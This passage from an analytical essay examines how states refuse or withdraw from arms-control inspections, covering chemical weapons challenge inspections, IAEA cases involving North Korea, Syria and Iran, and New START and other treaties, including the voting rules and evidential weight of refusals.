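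Zanders and colleagues found the practical effect of the American conditions unclear because nobody had fully exercised them. They also worried that other states would copy them, pointing to similar legislation in India and, to a lesser extent, Russia. If a president did refuse an inspection, other governments would know that the United States had breached the procedure, but they would learn little about chemical weapons because the president could be protecting any secret.

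### A flat refusal, step by step

A government that turned away an inspection team with a valid mandate would probably have a legal argument ready. China, Iran and Russia have held that a state may request a challenge inspection only after exhausting all consultation procedures, and Greengarden expected Syria to make the same argument. The European Union disagrees, and the treaty text better supports its position. Article IX encourages states to consult first "whenever possible", but "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. The negotiators had also softened an earlier draft by changing "shall" consult to "should".

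The Director-General would report the refusal to the Council at once. An OPCW official told Zanders and colleagues that the Council can meet in special session within two or three days when a state denies access during a routine inspection. The Council would already be following a challenge inspection, so it could hardly take longer to meet. Zanders and colleagues thought members would regard a blanket refusal of access during a routine inspection as a "fundamental violation" of the Convention. The case could then move through three bodies.

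| Body | What it could do about a refusal | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Demand a remedy by a deadline, recommend action to the Conference, or take an urgent and grave case to the UN | 28 of 41 |
| Conference of the States Parties | Suspend rights and privileges, recommend collective measures, or refer a grave case to the UN | Two thirds of members present and voting, if consensus fails |
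| UN Security Council | Impose binding sanctions or authorise force | 9 of 15, with no permanent member voting against |

The Council's first move would probably be to demand that the state admit the inspectors by a certain date. That requires the votes of two thirds of the full membership, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A refusing state therefore needs few supporters on the Council if enough governments prefer not to be involved. If 25 members supported the demand, six opposed it and 10 abstained, it would fail despite a majority of more than four to one among those who took a side.

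It is also uncertain whether the Council could declare the state in violation. Ralf Trapp, who advised during the negotiations and later worked for the OPCW, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that the Convention is vague about who decides. He infers from the voting rules that the Council does have this power. It decides by majority so that it can act quickly on suspected violations, and it must review the inspectors' report and address whether any noncompliance has occurred. The American reading is based on the same words and on the history of the compromise behind them. Trapp's interpretation fits the Council's role better, but a refusing state would cite the American one.

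A vote against the accused state is easier to win in the Conference, which could meet in special session within about two weeks. It must seek consensus first, but after a pause it can vote. A decision then needs two thirds of the votes cast, so abstentions don't help the accused. In June 2018 members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. That was 77% of the votes cast, although many of the 152 states attending took neither side.

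Under Article XII, the Conference can restrict a state's rights if the state fails to do what the Council has asked to resolve a compliance problem. A state that ignored a demand to admit inspectors could lose its vote for that alone, even if no one had established a substantive violation. The Conference can also recommend collective measures where prohibited activities may seriously damage the Convention's purpose, but members would then have to address what the state had been doing.

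Losing a vote in The Hague is a mild penalty for a government hiding a stockpile. Harsher penalties would have to come from individual states or from the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto. Zanders and colleagues point out that UN inspectors in Iraq had sanctions and the threat of force behind them, which an OPCW team would not. A refusing state allied with a permanent member could expect little more than condemnation and perhaps suspension.

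### Why nobody had tried it

All of this is hypothetical. Trapp noted in 2019 that members had never invoked the procedure, and in a 2020 note Greengarden was still urging the United States to request the first challenge inspection.

Tucker recorded in 2002 that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Iran denied the charge, and the United States never requested a challenge inspection, which might have settled it. Trapp's partial explanation is that states resolved most concerns, sometimes slowly, through bilateral talks or with technical help from the OPCW. This explains why states didn't request inspections over late declarations or missing legislation, but not why they didn't request one after publicly accusing another member of having a secret arsenal.

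In the Iranian case, Jonathan Tucker suggested that the United States may have been reluctant to reveal its intelligence. An accuser must supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, this does not mean the accuser must hand over everything it knows, and certainly not sensitive intelligence. But a request without the best evidence may not persuade anyone, and even naming the exact building reveals something about the accuser's sources.

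Accusers may also fear a retaliatory inspection of their own sites. Greengarden thought that several states could reduce this risk by making a joint request, and that the Council would probably block a baseless request made in revenge. The second point is too optimistic, because blocking any request takes 31 votes. That rule makes it harder for a suspect's friends to block a serious request, but also harder for the Council to block a spiteful one.

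The most persuasive explanation is that accusers fear the inspectors will find nothing. Inspectors may arrive too late, look in the wrong building or let the state cover too much equipment, and the state will then present their report as proof of innocence. Zanders and colleagues argued that a false accusation would damage the Convention less than an unclear result against a state that really had withheld important data. Greengarden replied that an accuser can always ask again, since the Convention sets no limit on the number of requests. That is legally correct, but a second request would have to overcome the publicity from the first.

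The problem gets worse the longer challenge inspections go unused. By 2002 some officials and analysts worried that the procedure would lose its credibility if nobody used it soon. Each year without a request makes the eventual first one look more hostile, which gives an innocent state more reason to resent it and perhaps to refuse. Because no state has yet requested one, there is also no record from which to estimate how often innocent and guilty states would refuse, so any likelihood ratio for a refusal is a guess.

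### Syria

Syria was the strongest candidate for a first request. It joined the Convention in 2013 under threat of Western military strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and then gave up the stockpile it had declared. The Council's decision that year gave members a stronger tool than Article IX. Inspectors were to visit any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council had no power to stop such a visit. Trapp found that members never used this tool either.

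When reports of new chemical attacks and doubts about Syria's declaration emerged, the Director-General set up special missions with the Syrian government's consent. These could start work without a formal accusation. But Trapp notes that they depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and lacked terms of reference negotiated by the wider membership. That made it easier for both governments to attack their methods.

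In April 2017 a nerve agent killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun. The United States said the aircraft responsible had come from Shayrat air base, and American forces fired missiles at the base. Syria invited the OPCW to visit both the town and the base, and Russia demanded that inspectors go without delay. The Century Foundation reported at the time that the United States showed little interest in a visit to Shayrat. American officials argued that the mission's task was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them, and that the base was therefore outside its mandate.

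Another reason to hesitate was that Khan Sheikhoun was in dangerous rebel territory, so inspectors might have been able to visit only the government's side. Some officials also feared that Syria or its allies would harm the inspectors and make it look like an accident. Experts thought it unlikely that inspectors would find anything at Shayrat even if the American account was true, because an aircraft crew could have brought the chemicals in shortly before the attack and left no trace. If inspectors found nothing, the Syrian government would have celebrated the result.

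Syria's invitation was only weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government that expected inspectors to find nothing would have been just as willing to send it. The proposed trip was a fact-finding visit, not a challenge inspection, but the same reasoning applies to a challenge inspection held after the evidence is gone.

A year later, on 7 April 2018, an attack with a chlorine-type chemical killed about 43 people in Douma. The United States, Britain and France responded by bombing three sites, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The OPCW had inspected Barzah twice in 2017 and had seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden reasonably treats that result with suspicion. The OPCW gave notice of the first inspection in January, but Syria postponed it on security grounds. The team arrived more than five weeks after the notice and did not see every area.

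Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist whom Greengarden interviewed, asked why a government with enough intelligence to choose bombing targets hadn't used it to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden believed the Council would not have blocked the request, since at least 12 members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes. One of them was the United States, which could not have voted because it was the accuser, but the other 11 would have been enough. He also thought Syria might refuse to let the team in, and that this would damage the whole system of challenge inspections.

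Other governments would have learned little about Syria from a refusal, because a joint panel of the OPCW and the UN had already blamed government forces for several chlorine attacks. For an observer who was 90% sure that Syria still had a chemical weapons programme, a refusal with a likelihood ratio of 2 would have raised that to 95%. A refusal would have been useful mainly because it put an undeniable procedural breach on the record for governments that were still unsure or claimed to be.

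The Convention's members eventually punished Syria by other means. In April 2020 the OPCW's new investigation team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and any chemical weapons it still had. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, stand for election to the Council and hold office in either body.

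The suspension came four years after the attacks at Ltamenah. It was based on investigators' findings that Syria had used the weapons and on Syria's failure to do what the Council then demanded, not on a refused challenge inspection. In 2025, after a new government had replaced Bashar al-Assad's, OPCW teams visited sites that Assad's officials had never declared.

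## What does the International Atomic Energy Agency do when it is refused access?

No state has yet refused a chemical weapons challenge inspection, since nobody has requested one, but several have turned away nuclear inspectors. The nuclear rules also provide better for refusals, because they let the IAEA's Board of Governors refer a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors can't do their work there, without first deciding whether the state is hiding anything.

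The rules come from a template safeguards agreement in the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons signs its own version, with nearly identical wording. Iran's is the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

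### From a closed door to the Security Council

On a routine inspection, inspectors see only agreed points inside places the state has declared. If the routine findings and the state's explanations aren't enough for the Agency to do its job, the Agency may ask for a *special inspection*, which can cover other places. It has to consult the state first and can enter those other places only if the state agrees. Either side can take a disagreement to three arbitrators, so a government could drag the matter out for months.

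Under paragraph 18, the Board may call on the state to take an action at once, even while arbitration is under way, if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

Paragraph 19 covers a state that still refuses access. If the Board concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons, it may report the state to the Security Council. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance earlier safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply more. A state can take most disputes under its agreement to arbitration, but paragraph 22 excludes findings under paragraph 19, so a government that disputes such a finding has to persuade the governments on the Board.

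The double negative in paragraph 19 is deliberate. According to a history by American participants in the negotiations, which Carlson draws on, the negotiators doubted that inspectors would ever be able to prove diversion. They wanted the Board to have its full powers "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". If the Board had needed proof of diversion, a guilty state's best defence would have been to refuse inspectors access.

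The Agency may be unable to verify a state's compliance even if the state hasn't broken its agreement. Trevor Findlay's 2015 study for Harvard's Belfer Center describes two cases from 1981 under an older type of agreement that covered particular plants. The Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify that fuel was staying in peaceful use at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Pakistan had stopped getting safeguarded fuel from Canada and was making its own outside safeguards, and the problem in India was similar. The Director General made clear that he wasn't accusing either government of breaking its agreement. Both governments accepted additional safeguards under political pressure, and the Agency could verify again.

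Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, the Board then calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the Agency can suspend the state's rights as a member. These measures would do little to deter a government set on building a bomb. The Agency's main tool is reporting to others. Olli Heinonen, who used to run the Agency's inspections, writes in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that it has neither the authority nor the means to physically stop diversion.

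### The argument over "non-compliance"

The governments that wrote these rules never defined non-compliance. The word does not appear in the NPT or in INFCIRC/153, and the Agency's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, a definition that Findlay fairly calls circular.

Pierre Goldschmidt, another former head of inspections, wanted a stricter practice. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he proposed that any special report by the Director General about a single state should count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General said otherwise. He thought the Board had set bad precedents by being lenient with South Korea and Egypt, and he partly blamed politics in the South Korean case. Findlay drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same cases. He thought any definition of non-compliance would fail in the marginal cases where the Board would need it,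 so the Board should keep its flexibility.

This dispute matters less for refusals than it seems to, because the glossary and Goldschmidt both list obstructing inspectors as an example of non-compliance. The harder question is whether the Board has to act on it. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under paragraph 19 it "may" report an inability to verify. Heinonen concludes that reporting is in practice at the Board's discretion. Carlson replies that "may" only confirms the Board's power to act on suspicion, and that the Board must report non-compliance once it has found it.

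Carlson's reading fits the history of the text better, but Goldschmidt noticed that the Statute sets no deadline. The Board can therefore wait so long that its duty to report is not very different from a choice. It first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006. After the second finding, in June 2025, it took fifteen months to report Iran, until September 2026.

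A report to the Security Council does not always lead to punishment either. In 2003 Libya admitted that it had secretly been working towards nuclear weapons, and then let inspectors go wherever they asked. The Board reported Libya to the Council "for information purposes only" and praised its cooperation, and by 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. Libya was treated better than any state that refused an inspection, although what it had done was worse.

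### North Korea: two gloves that didn't match

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process and found that the two did not match. Hans Blix, then Director General, compared them to a pair of odd gloves in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had both plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown inspectors, and the analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium several times instead of once. Inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

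Findlay puts the initial discrepancy at 60 grams, below the Agency's 100-gram threshold for formally counting one, and the inspectors debated whether to tell Blix at all.

The Agency looked for the waste, which is far harder to hide than the plutonium itself. A few kilograms of the metal are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre seemed like possible storage sites. In September 1992 Agency officials visited one of them, which the North Koreans described as a one-storey building, and saw military equipment. Satellite pictures from its construction later showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, pictures showed that somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees.

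North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the Agency had relied on intelligence from another country. On 9 February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection, the first the Agency had ever requested at an undeclared site. On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access was essential and urgent. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on 10 March North Korea cited an American and South Korean military exercise and its own "state of semi war" as reasons not to receive a team, and that Blix answered that a state of semi war could not impede safeguards. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

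Blix then offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets at the two sites, provided that inspectors could still take samples. North Korea said it was willing to consult about the agreement in general but would not discuss a special inspection. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and, separately, found that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993) reports that China and Libya voted against, while Pakistan, India, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

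The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to a weapon, and it didn't need to. There were good reasons to suspect diversion, mostly from the samples and the satellite pictures. The refusal added to the suspicion mainly because North Korea turned down limited sampling. A government with a military store and nothing nuclear in the basement could have accepted that sampling and disproved the allegation with little harm to itself.

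On 11 May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT and to comply with its safeguards agreement, but imposed no penalty. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors make their usual measurements, which would have helped them work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. In June the Board concluded that North Korea was widening its non-compliance by preventing the Agency from checking the history of the reactor core.

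### Syria: a finding without a special inspection

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The following June the Director General told the Board that the Agency had received information that the building was a nuclear reactor, which Syria would have had to declare. Inspectors visited the site that month and took samples, in which they found particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria did not let them return or visit other places the Agency wanted to see.

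The Agency could have followed the procedure it used with North Korea, and the United States urged it to. But according to *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011), Yukiya Amano, then Director General, never asked for a special inspection. Amano instead checked American intelligence against public information, and in May 2011 concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs writes that the Agency's experts were virtually certain, and that its lawyers added the cautious wording.

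On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it and failing to provide the design. The resolution passed by nearly three to one, not counting abstentions. Russia and China voted no and many members abstained, so there was no prospect of action in the Security Council.

The Board based this finding on what Syria had built. Syria's refusal of access explains why inspectors had to rely on photographs and one set of samples, but the Board didn't treat the refusal as proof. It also didn't find a substantive violation, because an NPT member may build a reactor as long as it declares it.

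Heinonen writes that no member openly challenged the Agency's technical findings in any of its non-compliance cases. But in Hibbs's account of the Syrian vote, many developing countries objected that "very likely" was too weak a basis for the finding, and their ambassadors described most of the abstentions as a vote of no confidence in the Agency. A state that refuses access can benefit from this kind of doubt. It keeps inspectors from collecting the evidence they need to be certain, and its friends on the Board can then object that the finding is too weak.

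In October 2011 Syria offered conditional access to Dair Alzour, but not to the other sites. Little changed until 2024, when the Agency was able to take samples at three places it suspected were linked to the destroyed building. In September 2025 it reported finding processed natural uranium at one of them. That supports the 2011 finding but does not settle what Syria wanted the reactor for.

### Iran: from limited access to almost none

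Iran's current dispute with the Agency began well before Iran was bombed. The United States withdrew in 2018 from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and from May 2019 Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a supplement to its safeguards agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. The Agency could then no longer monitor the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Meanwhile, inspectors were asking about traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared.

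As with North Korea, the Board's resolution on Iran of 12 June 2025 combined a finding of non-compliance with a finding of inability to verify. It also reaffirmed that action by Iran was essential and urgent. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council at that point.

Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA Director General's report of June 2026. Iran's refusal began only on 2 July, when its president signed a law suspending cooperation.

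In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the Director General, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for returning to all declared sites, including the bombed ones. This was roughly the kind of alternative arrangement that Article 76(d) of the safeguards agreement requires when "unusual circumstances" lead a state to limit access. According to Carlson, no state had used that article by 2022. The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran told him the same day that the agreement was terminated.

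The Agency and Iran made their arguments most clearly in letters in early 2026. The Agency wrote that without reports and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 6 February the Agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, and asked to check the contents. Iran repeated its position. Three weeks later the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped for a second time.

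Inspectors returned on 1 June 2026, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. That month the Board repeated its finding of non-compliance, and on 9 September it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The report imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China could veto any that the Council proposed.

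Esmaeil Baghaei, the spokesman of Iran's foreign ministry, said that the Board had reversed cause and effect. He said inspectors can't reach the sites because two countries bombed them, and that the Board demanded access without acknowledging the attacks. He added, correctly, that about a third of its members had not supported the resolution. By early December 2026 the two sides were no closer to agreement, and Iran was still ruling out talks on inspections while American threats continued.

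Part of this reply is strong. Grossi himself pointed out, on the day the first attacks began, that the Agency's members had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter. He accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. It would be odd if a state attacked in this way owed exactly the same access the week after as the week before, and the Agency's withdrawal suggests that it agreed.

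But the attacks cannot excuse what Iran did before them. The Board's first finding concerned six years of poor cooperation, and it adopted the resolution the day before the attacks began. Baghaei's claim that Iran's alleged violations resulted from the attacks responds to the complaints of 2026 but doesn't address those of June 2025.

The Agency says Iran cannot legally suspend safeguards "under any circumstances". The text of the safeguards agreement supports this. Article 26 keeps the agreement in force for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, and Article 76(d) already deals with emergencies by requiring another arrangement. Iran was entitled to insist on special procedures for damaged sites, but it gave up the ones it had in the Cairo agreement without replacing them.

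### What a refusal shows after an attack

Bombing a state makes its later refusals weaker evidence of a violation, because even an innocent state then has a good reason to refuse. Suppose that 60% of violators and 10% of innocent states would refuse access in peacetime. If the probability that a state is a violator was 20% beforehand, a refusal raises it to 60%. If 80% of violators and 60% of innocent states would refuse after an attack, a refusal raises the probability from 20% to only 25%. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make a refusal as strong evidence after an attack as before it.

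Physical danger explains some of Iran's refusals better than others. The Agency counts 13 declared facilities that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect, but in the months before its June 2026 report, its inspectors got into only the three units at Bushehr. Iran had reported several attacks on the Bushehr site that spring, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor. If inspectors could work there, danger is unlikely to be the only reason they were kept out of every laboratory and research reactor in the country.

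That makes the procedural breach clearer at the undamaged sites, but it isn't much evidence of a weapons programme. A government hiding uranium in a tunnel would lose nothing by showing inspectors a small research reactor elsewhere, and might do so to look cooperative. Closing nearly every site looks more like a protest, or like withholding access to use it in negotiations.

Fear of another attack better explains Iran's secrecy about the uranium itself. The Board wants the Director General's reports to include the location, quantity and enrichment of Iran's stockpile. The United States sits on the Board, and the June 2026 report became public six days after its date. A government that had moved its uranium out of reach of American bombs would not want the new location in such a report, whether it was innocent or guilty.

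In February 2026 the Agency, which still did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant, offered to examine the plant's design at an office in Tehran instead of on site. This would have removed the danger to inspectors, but not Iran's worry about who would learn the location. If Iran rejected an offer to let inspectors count the uranium and keep its location out of anything the Board receives, its refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. Iran's agreement with the Agency already has a similar provision for design information, since the Agency must be willing to study especially sensitive material inside Iran without taking it away.

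The longer inspectors are away, the less they can learn when they return. Before the attacks, they had verified all but eight kilograms of Iran's estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If they eventually find only 400 kilograms, the missing 41 would contain almost 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. At 25 kilograms, the Agency no longer rules out the possibility of a weapon. Iran could say that the rest was under the rubble, and inspectors might never be able to show otherwise.

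## How do other treaties and international courts treat refusal and withdrawal?

The chemical and nuclear treaties oblige a state to admit inspectors. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which in 1990 capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Soviet bloc, let a state lawfully turn some inspectors away. Refusal is weaker evidence of a violation when the treaty permits it.

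### When a state may say no

Each CFE member declared where it kept the weapons limited by the treaty. Other members could inspect those places, up to a quota, "without right of refusal", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*. A team could also ask for a challenge inspection of an area where the host had declared nothing. The host had two hours to decide and "shall have the right to refuse", according to the treaty text in the Federation's *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*.

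Section VIII sets no penalty for refusing an inspection, but a host that refused had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. If its internal security forces kept some there, it had to let the inspectors see them. The refused request didn't count against the inspectors' quota, and they could immediately name another area or a declared site.

This isn't strictly a refusal, because the host denies inspectors nothing they were entitled to. The host would breach procedure only if it failed to give the assurance. Saying no is also weak evidence of cheating, because innocent governments will use a right that has so little downside for them. If 60% of violators and 50% of innocent states would say no, a "no" raises the probability of cheating from 20% to only 23%.

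The negotiators could allow refusals because the treaty permitted each bloc 20,000 tanks. A government that hid a dozen gained almost nothing, and one that hid a thousand would have had to keep refusing inspections in many places.

A single secret nuclear explosion matters much more than a dozen tanks, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not let a host refuse an inspection. Each member "shall permit the Organization to conduct an on-site inspection on its territory". The host's other duties and its right to protect unrelated secrets are much the same as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A clause quoted by the Open Nuclear Network (2024) encourages members to consult each other first, but here too a host couldn't use it to keep inspectors out.

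Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the vote before an inspection protects the accused state. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve an inspection, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A state that had secretly tested a nuclear bomb might therefore never need to refuse an inspection if 22 members of the test-ban treaty's council abstained.

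If the Council did approve an inspection and the state refused, the Council or the full Conference of members could ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the Conference could suspend its rights under the treaty. Either body could also take the case to the United Nations, though the Council could do so only if the case was urgent. The Conference could recommend collective measures, the treaty's term for sanctions, where "non-compliance with the basic obligations" may damage the treaty's purpose. Those obligations are in Article I, which bans the explosions, so a government that supported the state would argue that refusing an inspection doesn't by itself qualify.

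Delay especially helps a guilty state here because the evidence decays. Inspectors would look for radioactive gases seeping out of the ground. One of them, argon-37, has a half-life of 35 days, so only an eighth of the original signal would remain after a 105-day delay. Xenon-133, with a half-life of about five days, would be virtually gone. A state could therefore let inspectors in after three months and still conceal most of what it wanted to hide.

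None of this has been tested, because the treaty is not in force. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of using a technique that muffles the seismic signal. No government can demand an inspection under the treaty to check this, so China has had no inspection request to refuse.

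### New START: one warhead below the limit

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. At a missile or submarine base, the host declared how many warheads sat on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The two sides also exchanged figures twice a year. They had completed 328 inspections by February 2023, according to the American Society of International Law's note *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

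In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. The United States decided not to renew the pause in June 2022, and on 8 August it gave notice that it intended to inspect. Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection within about a day. It relied on a clause, quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, that permits temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States, so only one side could inspect.

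The Americans replied that Russian inspectors could come on commercial flights or authorised aircraft, and that the clause was meant for particular problems at particular facilities. The American argument was stronger. Even if the complaint about travel had been true, it had nothing to do with conditions at any Russian base, and an exemption that covers every base for as long as a political dispute lasts is hard to call exceptional or temporary.

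Russia blamed the pandemic for cancelling an earlier inspection, which didn't help its credibility. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) records that in January 2022, the month before it invaded Ukraine, Russia accepted a Latvian inspection near the Ukrainian border under a separate European agreement, then cancelled it over Covid-19.

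In November 2022 Russia also called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides were supposed to settle such disputes. New START required the meeting to be held within 45 days of the date requested. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia had failed to comply on both the inspections and the meeting.

The State Department was much more careful about the warheads. Russia had last declared 1,549, one fewer than the limit. The department wrote that it was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, but it thought Russia was likely under it at the end of the year. Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, quotes the department as writing, "While this is a serious concern, it is not a determination of noncompliance." Washington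 therefore found two procedural breaches but no substantive violation, and on the main limit it in effect found that it could not verify compliance.

Not everyone distinguished refusing inspections from exceeding the warhead limits. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee responded that American military planners needed "to assume Russia has or will be breaching New START caps". This is defensible as advice to planners, since preparing for extra warheads that don't exist may do less harm than ignoring ones that do. But it is still a presumption of noncompliance, and it does not establish how many warheads Russia had.

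The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) also criticized the State Department, calling its reassurance about Russian numbers "little more than wishful thinking" because the treaty's verification rules were so weak. The warning is fair for small excesses, since these inspections could cover at most ten missiles a year. But if the inspections revealed so little, losing them made little difference, so Russia's refusal can't be the main reason to distrust its total.

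### Suspension and expiry

On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), before resuming he wanted the United States to cut off support for Ukraine, and France and Britain to join arms control talks. As legal grounds for the suspension, his foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and argued that American hostility had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Russia had signed. It also promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

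Russia could have left New START lawfully. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains that either side could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal would also have freed the United States from the treaty's limits. By suspending the treaty instead, Russia could hope to stop the inspections while keeping the ceiling on American warheads.

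The United States called the suspension legally invalid, so it treated each missed notification as a further breach. It responded with countermeasures, which international law allows if they are proportionate and reversible. In March 2023 it withheld its own half-yearly figures. It later published its total of 1,419 warheads anyway, then stopped its routine notifications in June.

Two years later, the suspicion about numbers had grown slightly. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated with "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. It said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department classed this as a "serious compliance concern", its term for cases where it suspects a violation but has not decided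 that there was one.

The refusal itself probably added little to that suspicion. Russia had openly tied it to the war in Ukraine, and a government angry about Ukraine would have stopped the inspections whether or not it was over the warhead limit, so the likelihood ratio was near 1. The last declared figure, 1,549 warheads, gave more reason for suspicion. Loading two more warheads onto one missile would have broken the limit, as would a submarine returning from long maintenance with its missiles aboard, unless Russia removed warheads elsewhere. The refusal mattered because it stopped the Americans from finding out whether Russia had exceeded the limit, though the U.S. Department of State admitted that even full inspections and data "would not have eliminated all uncertainty".

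New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used its one permitted extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits informally for another year; President Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister then said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In late September 2026 the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

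Russia therefore lost very little by refusing for three and a half years. It stopped receiving American data and notifications, but it had already stopped providing its own. When DiNanno explained why Washington would not have wanted to extend the treaty, he mostly cited China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, and he did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit.

### Leaving the whole treaty

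A state that doesn't want inspectors can also leave the agreement that lets them in. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives every member the right to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The withdrawing state must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events are.

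North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March 1993, about two weeks after the Agency's Board demanded access to two suspected waste sites. It cited a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and what it called the Agency's partiality. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official copies, questioned whether such reasons met the treaty's conditions for withdrawal. On 11 June, with one day of the notice period left, North Korea agreed in talks with the United States to suspend its withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary.

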